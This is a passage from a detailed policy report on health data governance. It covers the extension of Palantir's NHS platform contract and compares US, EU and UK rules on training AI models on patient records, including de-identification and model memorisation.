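The government was already reviewing the contract. According to a *Financial Times* report that Hegarty quotes, the review found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. This is plausible, because NHS England took more than 15 months to choose Palantir. Hegarty objects that nobody needed to replace the company so quickly, since Palantir would have had to keep helping for up to two years after the contract ended.

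On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run for two more years and end in March 2029. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*, reports that Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". The government will start formal procurement of a replacement in the second half of 2027 and expects it to take 18 months. It wants open standards and more British technology, but foreign companies may bid. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

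Campaigners disagreed about what the decision meant. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) called it a victory and a government climbdown. Hegarty's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026) said Palantir appeared to have achieved the lock-in that Foxglove had warned about. Palantir welcomed the decision as good news for patients and the NHS.

Letting the contract expire and using the full 24 months of help would also have kept Palantir involved until March 2029. But Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, told MPs that the NHS would have to stop developing the platform during a move so that its replacement could catch up. An extension lets hospitals keep adding tools for longer, which helps patients if the tools work but leaves more to rebuild later.

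The lock-in in 2026 was therefore partly due to timing. To finish an 18-month procurement by March 2027, the government would have had to start by September 2025. Once it missed that date, it could not easily use its right to leave after three years, even if the exit terms were well written.

The new timetable is also tight. If procurement starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months, it will finish at the end of 2028, leaving three months to move more than 100 trusts to a new system. If it starts in October, it will finish just as Palantir's contract ends. Good Law Project says a transition process will begin in January 2027, which could save some time. If the work still runs late, the government could pay for Palantir's exit help or use one of the remaining one-year options, but either would keep the company in place beyond the date Frith announced.

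### Does the platform help patients?

By the end of May 2026, 139 trusts were live on the platform and 137 of them reported benefits, according to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits*. Ministers credit the platform with helping 100,000 patients to have procedures and have said it could bring benefits worth up to £2.4 billion over time. Officials say it let them set up a meningitis B vaccination programme within weeks.

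It is hard to know what would have happened without Palantir's software. Hospitals were already trying to shorten their waiting lists after the pandemic, and many were adopting other software. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health research organisation, told the committee that nobody could be sure of the benefits without an evaluation that takes these other changes into account.

Waiting lists are a particularly unreliable measure. If a hospital uses the platform to find 500 people on its list who have died or already had treatment, it can remove them and report a shorter list. This saves staff from contacting the wrong people, but it does not by itself get anyone else an operation sooner. Hospitals can also find and remove these entries with other software.

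Results vary between hospitals and tools. Digital Health News reports a *Financial Times* analysis in which a few hospitals accounted for much of the reduction in waiting lists. The Health Foundation (2026), a charity, studied OPTICA, a tool on the platform for planning when patients can go home. In sharp contrast to NHS England's claims, the charity found no evidence of a measurable improvement in discharges at the trusts that used it. That result covers only one tool. Hennessy said the trusts with the least technology beforehand did seem to benefit, which is plausible if they were replacing spreadsheets and paper.

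The presentation of the figures was also disputed. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* responds to complaints from journalists and the public after NHS England added a caveat to its website about whether the platform had caused the improvements. Good Law Project says Frith's November statement repeated a figure the regulator had criticised as misleading. It also says freedom of information requests showed that 29 trusts that were supposed to be benefiting had not used the system.

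Imperial College London is leading an independent evaluation, but NHS England did not award the contract for it until February 2026, and the final report is due in 2029. The government has extended Palantir's contract without the results, and it will start choosing a replacement before the final report appears. Earlier findings would help it decide which tools are worth rebuilding.

### Objections to Palantir's other work

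Many of Palantir's critics object to the company for reasons unrelated to patient records. Foxglove points to its support for US immigration agents and for Israeli forces in Gaza, and to the political views of its co-founder Peter Thiel. Someone who holds these objections may not want the NHS to pay Palantir even if none of its employees sees a patient's name.

Preet Kaur Gill, Frith's predecessor as health innovation minister, told the committee that the NHS could not choose suppliers by political preference, though it would take account of any breach of the law. This rule is fair, because otherwise each new government could drop companies it disliked. But a health service also needs patients to share information, and they may be less willing to do so if they distrust the supplier, however well it protects the data.

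Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*, reports a letter in which Frith linked mistrust of the company to about 60,000 more people opting out of data sharing in four months. The opt-out covers research and planning. The National Data Guardian wrote in June that the opt-out did not apply to Palantir's platform, which the NHS was then using only to support care. She later withdrew the passage because it was outside the scope of her statement and might have caused confusion. If her description was right, these patients' records stayed on the platform while medical researchers lost access to them.

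In October the National Data Guardian's *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026) recommended giving trust "substantial weight" when the NHS evaluates suppliers, but did not say whether Palantir should be replaced. Replacing the company would satisfy people who object to its other work, but the argument about access would continue because a new supplier's engineers would probably also need administrator rights to keep the system running.

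## What does United States law protect, and where does it stop?

NHS England controls Palantir's use of patient records mainly through its contract. American hospitals also rely on contracts with their suppliers, but HIPAA limits what those contracts can allow. HIPAA applies only to certain organisations, so the same blood test can have strong legal protection in one company's database and very little in another's.

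HIPAA's limits are partly an accident of history. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, Congress passed HIPAA to help people keep their health insurance, fight fraud and standardize electronic billing. The law told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write privacy standards if Congress did not pass a privacy law by a deadline. Congress missed the deadline, and the rules HHS wrote follow the billing system. They cover insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, healthcare providers that send claims electronically, and the business associates of all three. A clinic that never bills an insurer can fall outside HIPAA.

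### One blood test, four holders

Suppose one of Anna's blood tests from March 2024 showed a raised liver enzyme, which can be a sign of heavy drinking. She drives a school bus, so she would not want her employer to see the result.

Anna's hospital doesn't need her permission to use the result for treatment, payment or "healthcare operations", which include checking the quality of care and running the organisation. Most other uses need her written authorisation or must fit a specific exception, such as research that a review board has approved. Anna can see the result, get a copy and ask for a correction, but she has no right under HIPAA to have it deleted. If the hospital misuses it, HHS can impose a penalty and her state's attorney general can sue. Anna herself can't sue under HIPAA, so the patients who object to AI scribes rely on wiretapping and state confidentiality laws.

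The hospital then sends the result to an AI vendor that predicts which patients will return. As a business associate, the vendor may use it only in ways that both its contract and HIPAA allow, and HHS can penalise the vendor directly.

Next, the hospital de-identifies the result and sells it, along with thousands of others, to a data company. HIPAA no longer applies, so it does not stop the buyer from training a model on the data, reselling them or working out whose they are. California, however, bans re-identifying patient data and requires contracts for the sale of such data to forbid it. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has also barred American companies from selling health data on more than 10,000 people, even if de-identified, to buyers linked to China, Russia and a few other countries.

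Finally, Anna downloads the result from the hospital's website and uploads it to ChatGPT. HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI is not working for the hospital when it answers her. If her doctor had put the same result into the hospital's own version of ChatGPT, OpenAI would have been a business associate. The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* gives a more ordinary example: HIPAA protects a pharmacy's list of a customer's prescriptions, but not the same list in the app the customer used to find a coupon.

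### When may a vendor train on patients' records?

HIPAA has no separate rule for AI. According to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), PHI may be used in an AI system only for a purpose that HIPAA already permits or with the patient's authorisation. This gives a vendor three main ways to train a model on patients' records.

HIPAA lets a hospital use patient records for its own operations, so it can ask a vendor to adjust a model to its patients, for example to predict who will miss appointments. The case is harder when the vendor wants to sell the improved model to other hospitals. A vendor acting as a business associate may combine several hospitals' records to analyse those hospitals' operations, but HIPAA does not generally let it use protected health information to develop products for itself. Many projects both serve the hospital and develop the vendor's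 product. If a model trained on a hospital's patient records helps that hospital this year and goes into the vendor's standard product next year, lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the training was for the hospital.

If the contract allows it, as Abridge's standard contract does, the vendor can de-identify the records and then use them to train any model. This is usually the simplest route for a vendor because patients don't have to sign anything and there is no dispute about whose operations the training serves.

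A patient can authorise disclosure by signing a form that describes the information, who will receive it and why. The patient can later withdraw the authorisation, but this does not undo what the company has already done in reliance on it, so a trained model can stay in use. Collecting signatures from 100,000 patients is also expensive, and some will have moved or died.

A review board can waive patients' authorisation if a study could not practicably be done without the waiver and the risk to privacy is minimal. A hospital can also share a limited data set for research without authorisation, as the University of Chicago did with Google. But a hospital usually needs authorisation to sell protected health information, and the courts in Dinerstein v. Google did not settle whether a software licence counts as payment.

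HIPAA also has a "minimum necessary" standard, under which hospitals and vendors should use no more PHI than a task needs, with exceptions that include treatment and uses the patient has authorised. A privacy report from the Senate's health committee (HELP) describes complaints that the standard is hard to apply to electronic records. Staff can black out irrelevant lines on paper, but separating them in a database is much harder. Model training makes the problem worse because developers often can't tell in advance which details will improve a prediction. Epic's researchers found that their models improved with more data, so a developer could argue that almost the whole chart is necessary.

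### Could a leaking model undo Safe Harbor?

A hospital that uses Safe Harbor must have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest that evidence that a model reproduces patients' information, or helps someone link records to people, could raise doubt about whether the hospital meets this condition, though they say the law is uncertain.

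HHS reads the condition so narrowly that published studies alone are unlikely to be enough. The model that revealed HIV diagnoses in Ronaghi and colleagues' study had also trained on notes that still contained names, so its behavior is weak evidence about models trained on Safe Harbor data.

Evidence about the hospital's own data would be much harder to dismiss. Suppose the hospital removes the 18 identifiers from its notes and trains a model on the edited notes. A tester then gets the model to produce a passage about a 54-year-old school bus driver who has been drinking since her divorce, and shows the hospital that a colleague could recognise Anna from it. The hospital would then have actual knowledge that Anna's note could identify her, and could not safely release it again under Safe Harbor without changing it. It could still argue that one recognisable note shows nothing about the other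 100,000.

The condition concerns what the hospital knows. If the hospital has already sold the records and a buyer outside HIPAA finds a leak in its own tests, HIPAA does not require the buyer to report it.

The condition also discourages hospitals from testing their models, because a test may reveal something that restricts what they can share, while a hospital that never tests can still say that it knows of no problem. Expert Determination handles this better, since the expert's risk estimate can include the results of attacks on the model. A model that was trained on identifiable records and can reproduce them may itself contain PHI, in which case sending it to another company could count as disclosing patients' records.

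### The Federal Trade Commission

Outside HIPAA, the main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. It has two tools for health data.

The Health Breach Notification Rule requires companies that keep personal health records outside HIPAA to tell users and the FTC, and sometimes the media, about a breach. The FTC's *Statement of the Commission On Breaches by Health Apps* (2021) interpreted the rule to cover apps that can draw information from several sources, and to count a company's sharing of health information without the user's permission as a "breach". The FTC had not yet enforced the rule. It wrote similar terms into the rule in 2024 and withdrew the statement in the second half of 2026. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* gives as one reason that the new rule had superseded the statement, so the withdrawal probably changes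 little for app users.

This rule would probably cover Health in ChatGPT, because the product can combine medical records with data from Apple Health. If OpenAI passed Anna's blood test to an advertiser without her permission, it would have to tell her. But the rule deals with unauthorised sharing, so it would not prevent a company from training on records if its users had agreed.

The other tool is the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC has mostly used it against companies that broke their own privacy promises. A company that clearly tells users it will train on their records is much harder to accuse of deception.

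The two best-known cases date from 2023. GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, had shared users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook and Google after promising not to. It paid $1.5 million, about 0.2% of its revenue the year before, in the first case brought under the breach rule. BetterHelp, an online therapy company, had shared email addresses and information from its intake questionnaire with advertising platforms. It paid $7.8 million in refunds, less than $10 for each of about 800,000 customers. The FTC brought that case under the FTC Act, which usually doesn't allow it to fine a company for a first offence.

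On 29 July 2026 the FTC, California and Utah sued Hims & Hers, a telehealth company that sells treatments for hair loss and other sensitive conditions. The FTC alleges that the company sent customer lists to advertising platforms such as Meta and Snap, and that tracking software on its website sent them information about what visitors did there. Morgan Lewis' *FTC and State Enforcement Action Highlights Expanding Privacy Risks* (2026) points out that the regulators used general consumer law instead of a health privacy statute. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) asks for civil penalties, which are available partly because the case includes claims about the company's subscriptions. The allegations remain unproven.

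Lawyers disagree about how active the FTC has been. Miliambro, Maniscalco and Batlle, in *FTC and States Sue Hims & Hers Over Privacy*, describe a "sustained series" of cases against digital health companies. But *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, finds only one other new FTC Act privacy case in the period before the Hims suit, a March settlement with the owner of the dating app OkCupid. Both descriptions can be right if most of the health cases came earlier.

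For AI, the FTC's power to order a company to destroy its algorithms matters more than financial penalties. In 2022 it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy any algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app had illegally collected from children. A company that expects to lose its model has a stronger reason to check where the training data came from.

### State laws

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, goes further than the FTC's rules. It covers health data that HIPAA does not, including information that a company infers about someone's health. A company must get consent to collect more data than it needs to provide the service a customer asked for, and a separate signed authorisation to sell the data. Customers can also demand that a company delete their data. If Anna lived in Washington, she could make a chatbot company delete her blood test, though it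 is unclear what that would mean for a model already trained on it.

The act also lets individuals sue, which neither HIPAA nor the FTC's rules do. The first such suit, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data that Amazon's software allegedly collected through other companies' apps. Nevada has a similar law but leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

State laws on AI in care mostly cover what patients must be told and who makes the decisions. California requires clinics to disclose when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 but still lets therapists use AI for administrative work. Texas requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. The same law requires providers to keep electronic health records physically in the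 United States, which is close to Murdoch's proposal that patient data stay where they originated.

| Law | Who can enforce it | Cases so far, or maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Health Breach Notification Rule | FTC | GoodRx, $1.5 million; the fertility app Premom, $100,000 |
| FTC Act | FTC | BetterHelp, $7.8 million in refunds; Hims & Hers, pending |
| My Health My Data Act (Washington) | Attorney general and individuals | First private suit filed against Amazon in 2025 |
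| AI message law (California) | Medical boards and the regulator that licenses clinics | Ordinary licensing penalties |
| AI therapy ban (Illinois) | State licensing department | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Health records and AI law (Texas) | Attorney general and licensing agencies | $5,000 to $250,000 per violation |

### Federal rules in late 2026

In November 2026 HHS made it easier for patients to move their records out of HIPAA's protection. HHS had proposed the new Privacy Rule almost six years earlier (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). Hospitals will have 15 days to give patients their records, down from 30, and Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that transfers to personal health apps will be free. Paula Stannard, who runs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, said she was "convinced" that the rule will improve data sharing and care coordination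 (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*).

Patients have good reasons to want this. Anna might need her records quickly for a second opinion, and hospitals have often been slow to hand them over. But the rule will also send more records to companies that HIPAA does not cover, and HHS has not added new protection for the records those companies receive.

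Stronger security rules have moved more slowly. In January 2025 HHS proposed changes that would require hospitals and their business associates to keep an inventory of their technology and use measures such as encryption and a second proof of identity at login. The current rule labels some safeguards "addressable", so an organisation can document why it has not adopted them. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* explains that the proposal would end the distinction between addressable and required safeguards.

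HHS has moved the expected date for finalising its proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The existing rule applies in the meantime. Opponents want HHS to withdraw the proposal, citing the government's estimate of about $9 billion in first-year costs, according to Paubox's *HHS regulatory agenda sets 2026 timeline for HIPAA updates*. Paubox sells secure email to healthcare organisations, so it would benefit from stricter rules.

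Congress may act first. Greig (2026), in *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill*, reports that the Senate unanimously passed a bill that would require healthcare organisations to meet minimum security standards, including a second proof of identity. Criminals entered Change Healthcare through a portal that did not require a second proof. The House still has to pass the bill.

HHS has so far only sought comments on AI in clinical care, asking in December 2025 how to speed up its adoption. EPIC replied in February that the department should protect patients from AI instead of trying to accelerate its use. It argued that training AI on PHI gives more people and organisations access to the records and makes improper disclosure more likely.

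### The Health Information Privacy Reform Act

The most ambitious proposal is a Senate bill that would protect health information held by organisations that HIPAA does not cover. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and physician, introduced it in November 2025, and the HELP Committee, which he chairs, approved a rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026.

Under HIPRA, people could see, correct and move the health data that a company holds about them, and have the data deleted within 30 days. According to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), a company would need written authorisation to sell, license or transfer the data or use them for marketing. The company could collect and keep only what was reasonably necessary, with an exception for research overseen by an ethics board. It could not give data to a government agency without a warrant or similar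 legal order.

The bill would also ban re-identification and require at least Expert Determination for de-identified data. This stricter standard appears to apply only to organisations outside HIPAA. If so, a sleep-tracking app would need an expert to determine that its data was de-identified, while a hospital could still use Safe Harbor for a full medical chart.

The bill seems to affect hospitals only through its section on AI. A Petrie-Flom Center article by the legal scholar Gary Hsuanyu Liu goes slightly further and says the bill would change nothing for them. *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, by the health-data company Sahha, quotes the committee's text, which would give HHS a year to write binding rules on how the minimum necessary standard applies to AI. The original bill asked only for guidance. The binding rules would cover both PHI and data from apps, and information used to "train,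 develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model. A hospital's vendor might then have to justify each kind of record it used.

The committee also removed a notice requirement that would have been useful to patients. According to the Senate HELP Committee's summary of the original bill, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, a company that received records through a patient's right of access would have had to explain that HIPAA no longer protected those records. Anna would have seen that notice when she connected her records to a chatbot. The notice would have cost companies little, though some users might have decided not to share their records after reading it.

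The bill is unlikely to become law this year. It went onto the Senate calendar on 4 August, and IFEBP's list of official actions on the bill, *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, shows none after that date. In November the Republicans lost their majorities in both chambers. *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the House was cancelling votes because too many members were absent. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will expire. Cassidy will no longer chair the committee, but the bill has Democratic support and someone could reintroduce it.

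Even if the bill passed, most of its protections would have to wait until HHS wrote the detailed rules, and it would have 18 months to write them. Companies could then challenge the rules in court. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down a 2024 HHS rule that gave extra protection to records about reproductive care. Liu thinks the bill would make new rules easier to defend because it gives HHS explicit authority, but expects officials who fear a lawsuit to write narrow ones.

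### Should Congress extend HIPAA?

The argument for extending HIPAA is that a blood test reveals the same thing about Anna wherever it is stored. She can't be expected to know that her hospital's patient portal and the chatbot on her phone come under different laws. Companies outside HIPAA can also change their terms, and the FTC's penalties have been small and came after the data had reached advertisers. The case is stronger now that federal rules encourage patients to send their whole medical records to apps.

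Industry's main objection is cost. Alston & Bird expect resistance from digital health companies, app developers and advertising platforms. A small company would have to write new consent forms, hire a de-identification expert and handle deletion requests, all of which would be much easier for a company the size of Google. The bill would also leave stricter state laws in place, so companies would have to follow Washington State's standard as well as the federal one.

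Some scholars who want stronger privacy protection doubt that HIPAA is the right model. Liu criticizes it for treating nearly all health information alike. New rules based on it, he argues, might protect a step count as strictly as a fertility log. He would tie legal duties to how much the data reveal. HIPAA also allows many uses without the patient's agreement, and its approach to de-identification is why a data company can buy Anna's result. Copying HIPAA for apps would repeat these weaknesses.

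In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, concluded that the HIPAA Privacy Rule impeded important research without protecting privacy as well as it should. Review boards and hospitals interpreted the rule in different ways, and requiring individual authorisation could bias a study because patients who agree may differ from those who refuse. A strict "minimum necessary" rule could also hinder medical AI if developers had to leave out unusual details that help a model recognise rare diseases.

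These objections are weakest against the bill's ban on re-identification, because few researchers need to know who the patients are. Even so, Congress would need to allow re-identification by people who test whether de-identification works. Latanya Sweeney, for example, had to identify Governor Weld to show that the Massachusetts data were unsafe.

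## How do European, British and Chinese laws treat the same data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people, whatever its business. A blood test result therefore stays protected when it moves from a hospital to an app, whereas under HIPAA it can lose its protection.

Suppose Anna had gone to a hospital in Lyon instead of an American one. The hospital, the vendor that predicts readmissions and the chatbot company would all have legal duties over her blood test result. So would the data company, if it could still trace the result to her. She could get a copy of the result, have it deleted in some circumstances, and sue for compensation if a breach of the law harmed her.

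The GDPR's definition of health data is also wide. Tian and Ning (2026) point out in *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* that it can include information that doesn't look medical but reveals something about a person's health. A phone's location history that shows weekly visits to an alcohol clinic would probably count. Health data are one of the GDPR's "special categories", like data on race and religion, which organisations may not process unless a specific exception applies.

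### Legal grounds for training

Under the GDPR, a developer that wants to train a model on patients' records needs two justifications. One is a lawful ground under Article 6, such as consent, a public task or the developer's legitimate interests. The other is an exception to Article 9's general ban on processing health data and other special categories of data. The most relevant exceptions are explicit consent, the provision of care, public health, and scientific research under EU or national law.

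Companies can often meet the Article 6 condition by relying on legitimate interest. To do so, a company must have a lawful aim, need the data to pursue it, and show that patients' interests don't outweigh its own. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of Europe's national regulators, confirmed in a December 2024 opinion that AI developers can train models on this ground if they pass this three-step test, according to the IAPP. But the opinion doesn't cover special-category data, such as health records, according to the legal news site Mondaq, so it doesn't settle when a company may train on hospital notes.

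Article 9 is the harder condition for a company to meet. The exception for care suits a hospital adjusting a model to its own patients more than it suits a vendor building a product for many hospitals. Explicit consent is expensive to collect, and patients can withdraw it. Many commercial projects therefore depend on the research exception, which varies with national law, so a project could be lawful in one EU country and unlawful in another.

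The GDPR does not precisely define scientific research, and governments are negotiating a definition. A 2026 proposal from the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, lists principles including independence, a contribution to the public interest, ethical standards and verifiable results. Work by a company laboratory that publishes its methods might count as scientific research under these principles, but a product team's use of recorded consultations to improve a note-taking tool probably would not.

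### When are coded records personal data?

In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in EDPS v SRB that the same coded record can be personal data for the organisation that sends it but not for the one that receives it. The case followed the failure of Spain's Banco Popular in 2017. An EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It replaced their names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to them, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. It then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them about this.

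The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release, summarises the ruling. Two of its findings matter for hospitals:

- Coded data are not personal data for everyone in every case. If the coding effectively prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
- The duty to inform people depends on what the sender knows when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not.

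The court was interpreting a separate law for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. The court sent the case back to a lower court.

A hospital that sends Anna's coded chart to a company must therefore tell her, which the Royal Free failed to do for its patients. The company's duties depend on whether it could reasonably identify her. A small start-up that receives only coded blood results might be unable to. The same chart could be personal data for Google if Google had location data it could match to the treatment dates, as Matt Dinerstein alleged in Chicago. The European test is stricter for a company that holds a lot of other data about people, whereas Safe Harbor requires the same 18 identifiers to be removed whoever receives the data.

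### When is a trained model personal data?

Under Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024), a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous just because it consists only of numbers. It counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the training patients directly from the model, including by statistical inference, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators decide case by case, taking into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used".

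A model trained on identifiable notes would almost certainly fail if someone could get it to reveal HIV diagnoses by typing in the details from an appointment reminder, because those details are easy to get. A model trained on coded histories that shows little memorization of a random label planted in each chart would be much more likely to pass.

Diagnostic classifiers are harder to judge. A membership attack may fail against nearly everyone and still succeed against a few patients almost every time. The EDPB gives no number for how unlikely a leak must be. Because the GDPR protects individuals, a regulator could reasonably consider the risk to the most exposed patients instead of the average risk.

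In one of Tonekaboni and colleagues' scenarios, a company's public tool for writing clinical notes leaks patient data without an attack. A user asks for an example about a woman in her 30s seen at a named hospital in a given month, and the tool returns a near-copy of a real patient's note. The note does not include the patient's name, but the patient has posted a photograph from a sleep laboratory online, and a reader could connect the two. Tonekaboni and colleagues treat the company as the controller and point out that permission to use the notes for research would not override its GDPR duties if the output is personal data.

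If a model contains personal data, a hospital that downloads and runs it is processing information about other hospitals' patients and needs its own legal grounds. Those patients may also be able to demand erasure, which is difficult in a trained model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. Regulators can still penalise the developer for the training. Developers need evidence that a model is anonymous, which gives them a good reason to test it for memorisation. HIPAA's "actual knowledge" condition gives them some reason not to test.

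### The European Health Data Space

At present a company that wants European records usually has to persuade a hospital to share them. From 2029 it will be able to apply to a public authority instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) sets up the European Health Data Space, in which organisations that hold health data must provide them for approved secondary uses. Suppose a company wants to train a lung-clot classifier on scans from French hospitals:

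1. The hospitals, as data holders, describe their datasets for a public catalogue. Insurers, disease registries and companies that make medical devices or wellness apps can also be data holders. Individuals and very small businesses are exempt unless a country decides otherwise.
2. The company applies to France's health data access body, a public authority. It names the people who would see the data, explains the project's expected benefit and, if it wants pseudonymised scans, shows why anonymous ones would not do.
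3. The access body has three months to decide, or six if the case is complex. A permit can last up to ten years, and the body can extend it once by up to ten more.
4. The hospitals have three months to deliver the scans, which the access body can extend to six. Only the body or a trusted third party may hold the key to the patients' codes.
5. Within two more months, the body normally makes the scans available in a secure processing environment, where it logs what the company's staff do.
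6. The company can download only non-personal data, after the access body has reviewed them. It must normally publish its results within 18 months of finishing the work.

The process could take eight months from a complete application to the first look at the data, or 14 if the access body uses both extensions.

The regulation allows research that develops products or trains AI systems if it contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care. It forbids using the data for advertising or for decisions that harm people, including decisions about jobs, loans and insurance premiums. It also forbids trying to re-identify patients. For any of these violations, the access body can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and exclude it from the system for up to five years.

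These rules would stop an insurer from using Anna's record to raise her premium. But they may not stop it from buying a risk model that another company trained under a permit and running it on information from her application form.

### Opting out

Patients don't have to consent to each project, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and reverse that choice later. An opt-out applies only to permits issued afterwards. If Anna opted out in May 2030, a company with a permit from April could keep using her record until 2040, or 2050 with an extension. If a hospital no longer needs to identify the patients in a dataset, it doesn't have to work out which record is hers to apply her opt-out. Countries may let public bodies override the opt-out for purposes such as disease surveillance or important research.

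### What can a technology company get?

Under a permit, a technology company could train a commercial model on pseudonymised records from many hospitals without negotiating with each one. It couldn't keep the records, and it could take the model out of the secure environment only if the model contained no personal data. A model that failed the EDPB's test should therefore stay inside. Access bodies will need a reliable way to check whether a model contains personal data. The European Commission has until March 2027 to set technical requirements for secure environments.

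The company would pay a fee based on the cost of assessing its application and preparing the data. Part of the fee can cover the hospital's own costs, but the hospital can't charge what the data are worth to the company. This limit should stop a hospital from using the fee to favour one company, and it helps small companies that can't afford a large deal. The drawback is that public hospitals could supply the data for a very profitable product and recover only their expenses.

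Companies will also have to share data of their own. Trade secrets do not automatically exempt a dataset, though an access body must refuse a request if it can't adequately control a serious risk to those secrets.

The rules on secondary use mostly apply from 26 March 2029. They will cover genetic and clinical trial data from 2031. Countries outside the EU will be able to join from 2035.

### What does the AI Act add?

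The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than the patient records they use. Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that medical AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, or a safety component of one. Some standalone systems are also high-risk, including those that prioritise emergency patients or set health insurance prices. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These rules will usually not apply to a tool that only transcribes consultations.

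The act does little about the attacks on models, because it sets no limits on memorisation, reconstruction or membership inference. A developer could meet the act's data-quality requirements with a model that still reveals parts of patients' notes.

Companies also have more time to comply. The EU amended the act through the AI Omnibus, a law signed on 8 July 2026 and published later that month, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for standalone high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS.

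Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This could help a developer check whether an X-ray model misses more disease in Black patients, because the check requires data on patients' race.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The AI Omnibus was part of the Digital Omnibus, a larger package that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The rest of the package would change the GDPR and is not yet law. The Council of the EU announced the governments' position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should agree its position in February, after which it will negotiate with the Council.

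The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have taken more pseudonymised records outside the GDPR. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that EU governments instead kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation.

Governments supported a clause that would make it easier to use personal data for AI on the ground of legitimate interest. The privacy campaign group noyb says in its article *AI* that this would in effect make any processing "in the context of AI" lawful without consent, and would mainly benefit large American companies that already hold huge amounts of data. It also points out that the clause's safeguards, such as a right to object, already exist.

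Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) defends the Commission's original approach, including a legitimate-interest clause for AI and an exemption for sensitive data that appear incidentally in training data. The practical case for the exemption is good, because a developer training on billions of web pages can't find and remove every mention of a person's illness.

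Neither proposal should give companies free use of hospital notes. Legitimate interest satisfies only Article 6, and companies would train on a patient's chart for its health information, so that information is not incidental. However, White reports that the governments' text also includes safeguards meant to allow sensitive data in AI training, so the effect on hospitals depends on the final wording. The change could matter more for the health information people share with chatbots.

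### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR as the UK GDPR when it left the EU, so a developer there still needs both a lawful ground and an exception for health data. CMS's *When AI forgets to forget* (2026) explains that training and using a model count as processing personal data if people can reasonably be identified from the model or its output. EDPS v SRB does not bind British courts, but the British regulator also accepts that data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another.

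British patients are also protected by the duty of confidentiality, which judges developed separately from data protection law. The duty continues after a patient's death. Using confidential information for purposes beyond direct care generally requires explicit consent, legal authority or a strong public interest. In England and Wales, the Health Research Authority can lift the duty for a medical research project when asking patients for consent is impracticable. A company that complies with the UK GDPR can therefore still act unlawfully if it receives named records without such a justification.

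The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes some research easier. Its definition of scientific research includes commercial and privately funded work, as long as it can reasonably be described as scientific. This definition favours companies more than the independence principle under discussion in the EU. Patients may also consent to an area of research when researchers cannot yet specify the exact project. The act relaxes the rules on automated decisions but keeps tighter limits on those that use health data. It also lets the government set standards for companies that supply health software in England, which could make it easier for hospitals to move data between suppliers. It leaves the duty of confidentiality in place.

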